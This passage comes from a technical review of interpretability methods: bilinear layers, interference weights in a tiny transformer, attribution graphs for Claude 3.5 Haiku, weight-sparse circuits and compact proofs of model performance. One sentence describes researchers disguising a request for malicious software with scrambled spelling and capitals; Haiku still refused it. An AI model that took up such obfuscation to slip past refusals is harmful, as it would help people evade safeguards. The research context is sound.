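If only $x_1$ is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. If both are present with the same sign, the first square is larger.

### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first trained a handwritten-digit classifier with a single bilinear layer. For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and the leading eigenvectors looked like parts of the digit. Two of the eigenvectors for "5" respond to its horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by 0.01 percent. The top eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs.

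This is a good result for compression. Ten eigenvectors per digit, each with 784 pixel values, take about 78,000 numbers. A classifier with a 512-wide embedding and a 512-wide hidden layer has about 930,000 weights. But accuracy measures only which digit gets the highest score, so the compressed version could still differ from the original in how confident it is.

Another test used a task whose rule was already known. The network had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular drawing of a 1 or its negative. Researchers had previously worked out this rule from an ordinary network using the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network, the rule was visible in the weights alone, as one large eigenvalue whose eigenvector compares the image with the drawing. The eigenvectors also showed that digit classifiers trained without added noise relied on stray pixels near the edge of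 the image. Pearce and colleagues used those pixels to build, by hand, a mask that made such a classifier misread digits.

### Eigenvectors in language models

In a language model's inner layers, it is less obvious which output directions to pick. Pearce and colleagues used directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called features, depend on the text used to find them, so the method no longer relies on weights alone.

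In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, one feature activates on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It requires both a negation and a negative sentiment, as in "not bad". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the matrix for the product of two inputs described above. The two corresponding eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only cases where the feature is active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit. In a broader test that included models of 162 and 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

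That figure covers only inputs on which the feature is active, and the correlations are lower elsewhere. A correlation of 0.75 also leaves 44 percent of the variance unexplained. The match also depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, even though its reconstruction error hardly changed.

Each feature has a short description, but describing all of them takes about as many numbers as the layer has weights. The story model's stream has 512 dimensions, and its autoencoders have 2,048 features. Two eigenvectors and two eigenvalues for every feature take 2.1 million numbers, and the direction that each feature writes to the stream brings the total to 3.15 million, which is about the number of weights in the layer. The list might be easier to read than the weights, but it is much less accurate. For a single feature, though,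 about 1,000 numbers replace a matrix with 131,000 distinct entries.

### The cost in loss

Removing the activation function raises the loss only slightly. On the children's stories, Pearce and colleagues got a loss of 1.337 with bilinear MLPs and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the gated design that many current models use. The SwiGLU model could match the bilinear one with 6 percent less training data. When both trained for the same amount of time, the difference in loss shrank to 0.001, because the bilinear layer runs faster.

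They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, whose SwiGLU layers multiply $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which becomes a constant one half when $\beta$ is zero. They lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained the model for another 280 million. Its loss ended up about 0.05 above that of a copy that kept its activation function, which means a 5 percent higher perplexity. They tried only one schedule, so a better one might reduce the gap.

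A few products don't seem to be enough to describe the nonlinear part of a trained MLP. Whipp added 16 of them to the best linear map for each MLP, and at the median they explained less than one additional percent of the variance. This doesn't conflict with the conversion of TinyLlama, because a full bilinear layer has thousands of products.

### Transformers without softmax

A transformer with bilinear MLPs still has softmax in its attention layers. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025) notes that softmax is in theory a polynomial of infinite degree. Designers who want a polynomial of finite degree have to replace softmax.

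Replacing only the exponential in softmax doesn't make attention polynomial. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) presents image models whose attention weights use a fourth power of the score, but each row is still divided by its sum. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) contains a proof that covers every such rule. If attention averages vectors that depend linearly on the input, its output can grow only in proportion to the input. A polynomial with a squared term would grow faster, so a polynomial attention layer has to give up averaging to compute anything beyond a linear map plus a constant.

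*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports language models of about 500 million parameters that do not use softmax in attention. Each head computes two tables of scores, multiplies them entry by entry, and uses the products as its attention weights. A model that also used bilinear MLPs needed about 4 percent more training data to reach the same loss as a standard one. It also had about 10 percent more parameters, since each head needs a second pair of query and key matrices. The author's estimate ranges from 15 percent worse than the standard model to 10 percent better. Models the size of GPT-2 small did much worse, possibly because the training recipe had been tuned for softmax at that size.

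Those models aren't quite polynomials, because they still normalize the stream and each head's queries and keys. A model in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) comes closer. It has two layers of bilinear attention and normalizes only once, with a single scale applied before the unembedding. But it has no MLPs, and its stream is only 256 wide.

*Reading Why* (2026) describes a small text classifier that is one polynomial from input to output, so the contributions of the input words add up exactly to its score. Putting GELU back into the feed-forward part changed accuracy only slightly, from 79.0 to 77.1 percent, but the contributions no longer added up to the score. The version with softmax reached only 65.7 percent, though it had no layer normalization and its learning rate was untuned.

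### The degree doubles with every layer

A bilinear layer's output is quadratic in its input. A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratics together, which gives terms of degree four, and $L$ layers reach degree $2^L$. The number of different products of four inputs, allowing repeats, that one can form from 768 inputs is

$$\binom{771}{4}\approx1.5\times10^{10}.$$

Each term needs its own coefficient for every output unit, so the expanded polynomial for two layers with 768 outputs has about $1.1\times10^{13}$ coefficients, roughly 800,000 times the layers' 14 million weights. Twelve layers would reach degree 4,096, with more than $10^{918}$ coefficients for a single output. Bilinear attention raises the degree faster, because each of its terms multiplies two quadratic scores by a value vector. One such layer has degree five, and two have degree 25.

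Taylor explains that the storage a tensor needs grows exponentially with its number of indices, so people store large tensors as products of small ones. A bilinear network's weights are already such a product. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly presents tensor theory's contribution to interpretability as description rather than efficiency. A commenter on the tensor-transformer post recalls that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran very similar experiments in 2022 but didn't publish them. The post's author replies that Redwood seems to have split ordinary networks into terms of different degrees, and accepts that this approach would fail on tensor transformers too, because the number of terms still grows exponentially.

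Low rank or sparsity could reduce the number of coefficients, as in the digit classifier, but a network may need interactions that a sparser design rules out. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) compares ten-layer bilinear transformers that must infer a function from examples in their input. The model with dense bilinear weights learned a cubic function. The sparse version could learn quadratic features but failed on the cubic because its layers couldn't combine those features into higher-degree ones.

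## Writing out every direct weight: a one-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

The activation function in an MLP blocks path expansion, but researchers can get around this by replacing the MLP with an imitation whose units are easier to interpret. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this to a small transformer they had trained at Anthropic. They then multiplied out all the remaining matrices and measured how many of the resulting numbers the model needs. Their paper is therefore an unusually direct test of whether an exact expansion can lead to a short description.

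### Six families of virtual weights

The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 ReLU units. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and its context has 1,024 positions. It has no layer normalization or biases. The embedding and unembedding account for 2.1 million of its 2.9 million parameters.

Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wide network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input while keeping few of its units active at once. Their transcoder has 4,096 units, called features, and each outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. Features are more likely to respond to just one thing, such as Chinese text, than neurons in an ordinary MLP, which often respond to several unrelated things.

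After this replacement, only fixed matrices lie between the tokens, the features and the logits. Multiplying these matrices gives a virtual weight for every pair, and the weights fall into six families. In the table, "tokens" includes the 1,024 positions, which have their own vectors.

| Family | What one weight gives | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | Direct effect of a token on an output | 21.0 million |
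| Tokens → features | Direct effect of a token on a feature | 21.0 million |
| Features → logits | Effect of a feature on an output | 16.8 million |
| QK | Attention score between two tokens, for one head | 104.9 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | Effect of an attended token on an output, for one head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens → OV → features | Effect of an attended token on a feature, for one head | 83.9 million |

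The total is 331 million, about 115 times the model's parameter count. Leaving the matrices unmultiplied would take about 4.5 million numbers, still about 1.5 times the parameter count. Neither version can reproduce the model exactly without the original MLP, because the transcoder's predictions are imperfect. An exact match requires adding back the transcoder's error at every token, and computing that error requires running the MLP.

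### Superposition and interference

Training can't set the 331 million virtual weights independently, because they are all products of the same few matrices. The table from tokens to logits has 21 million entries, but they are all computed through 256 dimensions. The connections are therefore in superposition, as features can be, and interfere with one another.

Suppose a stream has only two dimensions and has to store three connections. "instit" writes (2, 0) and "utions" reads (3, 0), so the weight between them is 6. "knowl" and "edge" use the other dimension in the same way. No dimension is left for "IN" and its continuation "E", so both use (1, 1), which gives a weight of 2. But the weights from "IN" to "utions" and from "IN" to "edge" are now both 3. Nothing in the text supports these two connections, yet both are larger than the one from "IN" to "E".

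Turner and colleagues found a case like this in their trained model. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". In its table from tokens to logits, the largest weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. They call this an interference weight, meaning a connection that joins two interpretable parts of the model through the stream but is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. If each entry of the table could have been learned separately, there would have been no reason for this one to be large.

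The model still gets the word right because its three paths make different errors. The direct path, including the position's contribution, gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". All three give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest combined score.

### Measuring what a weight does

Because the size of a virtual weight can be misleading, Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two other ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over text. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Both are in nats, the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms.

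For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to $j$. This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The helpfulness is

$$\mathbb E\big[\ln\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+sw\,\mathbf 1_{j=t}\big],$$

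where $t$ is the correct token and $\mathbf 1_{j=t}$ is one if $j$ is correct and zero otherwise.

For example, if two sources both have an activation of 1, a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 is about 18,000 times as effective as a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million, because the first token is much more likely to come next. Removing the smaller weight raises the loss by 0.86 if its token comes next and lowers the loss by 0.14 if it doesn't. The weight therefore helps on average only if that token comes next more than 13.5 percent of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens of text to estimate the average effect for a sample of weights.

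The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second. Sorting hardly changes the list for a feature that responds to Chinese text, because its largest weights already lead to fragments of Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and similar languages, but its largest weights lead to Arabic letters. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, though some harmful weights stay near the top.

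The largest weights are misleading for a third feature, which is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions, but positions also reach it through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, so the feature depends little on where in the text the line break is. The direct weights that matter are negative ones from spaces and other blank characters, which keep those tokens from activating the feature as easily as a line break does.

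### How many of the weights the model needs

When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights, the loss on new text rose by only 0.01 nats, from 3.38. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by 0.07 nats in total, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 7 percent. But the remaining 15 percent is still 50 million of the 331 million weights, 17 times as many as the model has parameters. With only 1 percent kept, the expansion is about as large as the original model, but its predictions are much worse.

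There is also no natural cutoff for removing weights, because their effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude with no gap between those that matter and those that don't.

Helpfulness gives a second estimate. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent helped on average. Counting only those with a statistically clear benefit still left tens of percent, or tens of millions of helpful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters. But most of the benefit came from a small minority. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness would take 2.43 percent of the weights, and keeping 99 percent would take 13.6 percent.

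The lower figure corresponds to about 8 million weights, not quite three times the size of the model. A model that kept only these weights might predict text fairly well. In the sample, the harmful weights undid about 8 percent of what the helpful ones contributed, so a filter that dropped all the harmful weights along with the least helpful tenth would recover most of the performance it gave up. If the effects simply added up, the model's loss would rise by only about 0.1 nats. But weights can have joint effects that don't show up when they are removed one at a time. Turner and colleagues didn't build this filtered model, because measuring the helpfulness of every weight takes a lot of computation even for such a small network.

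Such a filter would also produce a description of a slightly different network. Removing harmful weights improves the predictions, but a faithful description has to reproduce the network's mistakes because they are part of its behaviour. Effectiveness is the fairer criterion for compression in the sense used here, and it led to the larger counts.

Turner and colleagues doubt that any other way of ranking these weights would do much better. They blame the basis, meaning the units between which they measured connections, and don't conclude that the model has no sparse description. A table with a separate row for each token can be dense even if the rule behind it is simple. If the model in effect sorts tokens by language or part of speech, a few connections between those groups might replace thousands of entries. That is plausible, but they haven't found such a basis. The model's loss was also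 still falling when they stopped training it after 98 million tokens, so a fully trained model might have a different share of useless weights.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time

A large model has too many virtual weights to score them all. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a 30-million-feature replacement for the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. That many features have about 450 trillion direct connections from earlier layers to later ones, even leaving out those that run through attention. Many would probably be interference. In a smaller 18-layer research model, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights (the top one in a million) joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say interference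 was the main reason the team turned to attribution graphs, which describe the model's computation on a single prompt.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales at their actual values, and add the transcoder's error back as a constant at each layer and position. The resulting model matches Haiku's output exactly on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds.

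The nodes of the graph are the tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times the sum of all the linear paths between them:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\,(d_s^{\,\ell})^T\,\pi_p\,e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector with which $t$ reads the stream. Each path $p$ from that layer to $t$ has a matrix $\pi_p$, the product of the OV matrices and frozen attention weights of the heads along it. A single backward pass through the frozen model computes all the edges into $t$ without listing the paths. These edges add up exactly to the input of $t$.

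Haiku's graph for "36+59=" is one of the clearer ones. Some features track the final digits, including one that responds to a 6 and a 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Others track the rough size of the sum, near 92, and together they single out 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the features for the final 6, which changed Haiku's output to 98. That fits the graph, since 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the tens digit stayed the same. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku's output was 91.

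The algebra explains why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. A feature that reads only the two numbers therefore can't detect all the sums equal to 5 without also responding to some other sums. The model has to recognize pairs of digits first and combine the results in a later layer.

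### How much of the graph one can drop

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To shorten it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ is now the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of each node on each other node, through routes of any length, is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

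Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically reduces the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500. The method ignores signs, so it won't drop two strong routes merely because they cancel each other, but it may also keep more than it needs.

The pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers pruned the graph for one invented acronym to 55 nodes, giving a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from the remaining graph rather than from errors and pruned nodes. It was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27. To make a graph readable, the researchers then group similar features by hand, which can lose more information.

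Even a perfect graph would cover only one prompt, and the transcoder used to build it is very large. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features on a billion tokens would take $3.8\times10^{20}$ operations for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that transcoder would have about 63 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the model itself.

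### What the graphs leave unexplained

The transcoder for Haiku averages 235 active features per token, and its normalized squared error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs is still 21.7 percent. The part it misses appears in a graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused it. They couldn't trace the source of the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

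They also ran the replacement for the 18-layer model without adding back the errors. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because they included only those the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, 50 percent agreement is far too low for the replacement to substitute for the model.

Freezing attention can hide the most interesting step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku should continue with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended there, which an induction head's rule would explain. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows Haiku copying the letter of the right answer, but not how the model determined which answer was right.

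Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, and that in many other cases the graphs were "essentially useless". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same method to study nine behaviours of Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, so those behaviours aren't a random sample of what the model does.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs. An attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each position. If 235 features are active at each position, a single score in one head can depend on about 55,000 pairs. A head's work may also be spread over several other heads, which makes the explanations harder to simplify.

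A graph can also match the model's output but misrepresent how the model computed it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same ordered list. Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this problem because a feature can write directly to much later layers, skipping steps that the model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer has a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduces them all to features in layer 1. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true computation is known, where transcoders can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step circuits with the same behaviour.

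Such a shortcut makes the description shorter and does no harm as long as the outputs match, but they may stop matching when the input changes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change inside the 18-layer model and its replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but diverged more with every further layer.

### Training for sparse weights

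One can also train a model whose weights are sparse from the start, instead of looking for a sparse description of a dense model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

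A description of such a model has to record where the nonzero weights are as well as their values. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each location takes about 11 bits, less than the 16 that models commonly use to store a value. The sparse model is therefore hundreds of times shorter to write down than a dense one with matrices of the same size, but the dense model would also be far more capable, so a fair comparison needs a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Some of that computation presumably goes into multiplying by zeros, so that ratio can't be used to compare the lengths of their descriptions.

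They measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node held at its average activation. A node is a single neuron or channel that a layer reads or writes. The circuits they found in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

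The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the whole network, so the 9 that matter for this task are a sizable share of the total.

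For lists inside lists, the model must choose between one closing bracket and two. It measures the depth of nesting by averaging a bracket detector's output over the whole context. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should underestimate the depth of a long enough list. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. They could also cause errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The long-list failure even occurred in dense models of similar ability. The description of the circuit correctly predicted the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit, which is a good sign that the description is accurate.

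Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results but doubts that the circuits generally show what the model does. Choosing which nodes to keep is a form of training. Drori cites earlier work in which similar methods did well on vision tasks by selecting parts of networks with random weights, which contained no learned circuit. He reports that nodes in the pruned circuits can serve different functions than in the full model, and that a circuit can behave very differently from the model on inputs slightly unlike those used to find it.

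Gao and colleagues also showed that deleting a circuit's nodes from the complete model badly damages its performance on the task. This means the nodes matter, but not that they do the same job in the model as in the circuit. The bracket circuit has better support because predictions based on it succeeded. But it is one of three circuits that the researchers worked through by hand, and they picked those three because they seemed simple.

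A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), avoids part of the problem by examining single weights without extracting a circuit. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But explaining each weight separately produces as many explanations as there are weights. The description would be shorter only if many weights shared one explanation.

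All these circuits come from models trained to be sparse. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they switched the quotation-mark type in the sparse model and transferred the change through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary. They also doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they haven't yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

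### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for a better basis in the weights of an existing model and doesn't retrain it. As Turner and colleagues describe it, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components. It rewards components that add up to the original weights, that are simple, and of which only a few matter on any one input. A later version, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses components of rank one, so that a matrix becomes

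$$W=\sum_c u_c\,v_c^T .$$

It estimates which components matter by removing them at random. Researchers have extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2.

An exact sum of this kind generally won't take fewer numbers than the matrix itself. In GPT-2 small, the first matrix of an MLP has 768 × 3,072 entries, or 2.36 million. A rank-one component takes 3,840 numbers, and if the matrix has full rank, the sum needs at least 768 components, or 2.95 million numbers. The sum could still shorten the description of what the matrix does on a particular input. If only 20 components mattered for some sentence, about 77,000 numbers would be enough. Shortening the description of the whole model would require finding components that never matter much, or a pattern that many of them share.

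Parameter decomposition doesn't remove interference either. A component in one layer still reaches a component in the next through the residual stream, and multiplying the two again gives virtual weights. Turner and colleagues expect the same kinds of useless connections among these weights. They suggest using their measures to recognize a better basis if someone finds one, since a researcher working in that basis should be able to discard the vast majority of the weights as ineffective or harmful.

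## Max-of-K transformers: measuring compression by the length of a proof

A proof covers every input, unlike a circuit or a pruned graph, which may fail on new prompts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the length of a proof to measure how well someone understands a model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes their method as a verifier, a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of them and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Running the model on every possible input gives a perfect bound without any explanation, but a good explanation should let a verifier get nearly the same bound with much less arithmetic.

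### Finding the largest of four numbers

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives 16.8 million possible sequences. The model has one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP, layer normalization or biases. It has 8,320 weights in total. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5 percent of the sequences. The models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy over all sequences.

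The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its QK table is almost rank one, because the largest component in its singular value decomposition is about 600 times the size of the next. That component hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, where the model gives its answer, and it rises steadily with the number the head attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it would. For the sequence 3, 10, 49, 50, the head therefore puts about 77 percent of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49. In the OV table, the largest entry in each row is on the diagonal, except in the rows for roughly the seven smallest numbers.

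### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. The next proof needs about four million times less arithmetic, because it treats the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path separately. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. These are enough because the head's output is a weighted average. In the sequence 10, 3, 50, 20, for example, a mixture of 10 and 3 can't favour a wrong answer more than the worse of the two would alone. If the model is right on 10, 10, 50, 20 and on 3, 3, 50, 20, and on the variants that repeat 50 or 20, it must be right on the original. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, so it counts some correct answers as failures and guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3 percent.

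This proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. To reduce that computation, Gross and colleagues group all numbers that are well below the maximum and assume the worst member of the group. They also take the worst case of each part of the model separately, even when no real sequence combines those cases. Suppose that in one case, one part contributes 10 to the right answer's lead and another contributes −10, while in a second case both contribute 0. The total is 0 in both cases, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Moving the shared variation from one part to the other before taking minimums avoids this loss, and this change alone raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

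The last two proofs in the table use the QK table's low rank. They compute its main pieces exactly and bound the remainder.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank QK, without multiplying out its matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

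The guarantees are averages over the 151 models, and the other figures are rounded to powers of two. For a model this small, the low-rank proofs need no less arithmetic than the sub-cubic one. They would need less with a much larger vocabulary, because the arithmetic in their QK part grows in proportion to the vocabulary's size rather than to its square.

The last column counts the values that a proof has to take directly from the model because the proof's explanation doesn't predict them. The low-rank proofs leave about 4,000 such values, half the number of weights. That is about the size of the 64 by 64 OV table, which Gross and colleagues couldn't bound without multiplying it out. By this count, the proofs compress the models only about twofold, with a guaranteed accuracy of 67.5 percent. Yet the one-line description "output the largest number" matches these models on 99.92 percent of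 sequences. That description is much harder to confirm from the weights than to write down, and the proofs measure how much work it takes to confirm it.

The savings grow with longer sequences. For K = 20, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, while the cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy. There is also some evidence that better explanations come with better guarantees. Among low-rank proofs of the same length, models whose QK table was closer to rank one got better guarantees, although in the clearest case closeness to rank one explained only 41 percent of the variation.

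### Why small errors add up

The weakest guarantee in the table comes from a remainder, even though that remainder is tiny. The QK table is a product of four matrices: the embedding on the query side, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and the embedding on the key side. After removing the main pieces of each, Gross and colleagues were left with four matrices that look like noise. The proof needs a bound on how much their product can change the difference between two scores in the same row. They tried several ways of bounding this in one model, where a step from one number to the next adds about 7 to the raw score.

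| Method | Largest possible difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the remainder and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Bound row differences, with some matrices multiplied out | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences, with nothing multiplied out | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

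An error of 0.3 steps is too small to make the head attend more to a smaller number than to the maximum. But a proof that has to allow for an error of 14 steps can cover little more than the sequences in which every smaller number is at least 14 below the maximum, which are roughly 40 percent of all sequences. A proof that has to allow for 390 steps is worthless, since the numbers span only 63.

The bounds are loose because each is calculated as if the worst output of one matrix were also the worst input for the next. In the trained model these directions are mostly unrelated and the errors largely cancel, but proving this would require the multiplication that the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

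Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) derives a bound for each layer from the bound for the one before:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l .$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the error bound after layer $l$, $\delta_l$ is the error added by an imperfect description of that layer, and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers would be about 41, even if the actual error stayed near 0.01.

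### Modular addition

Max-of-K models have no MLP. The best-known small model that does have one adds two numbers modulo $p$, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. Its weights show no obvious pattern, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the network turns addition into rotation about a circle. It represents each input $a$ by $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$ for a few frequencies $\omega$, which are multiples of $2\pi/p$. It then combines these into the cosine and sine of $\omega(a+b)$, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

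$$\sum_\omega \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big).$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. At a wrong one, the waves are out of step and give a lower total.

Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the MLP but not how it gets from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained that step for a simpler version, with $p = 59$ and every attention weight fixed at one half. Averaging the two inputs gives

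$$\tfrac12(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b)=\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}2\,\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}2,$$

so the MLP receives half the angle it needs and has to double it. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, with some phase $\phi$ at its input and almost exactly $2\phi$ at its output. The sum over neurons then approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}2+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big).$$

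Each neuron in effect computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles cover the whole curve. A neuron's frequency, phase and rectangle width are therefore enough to describe it approximately. For 512 neurons, that is 1,536 numbers, compared with 131,072 weights in the MLP.

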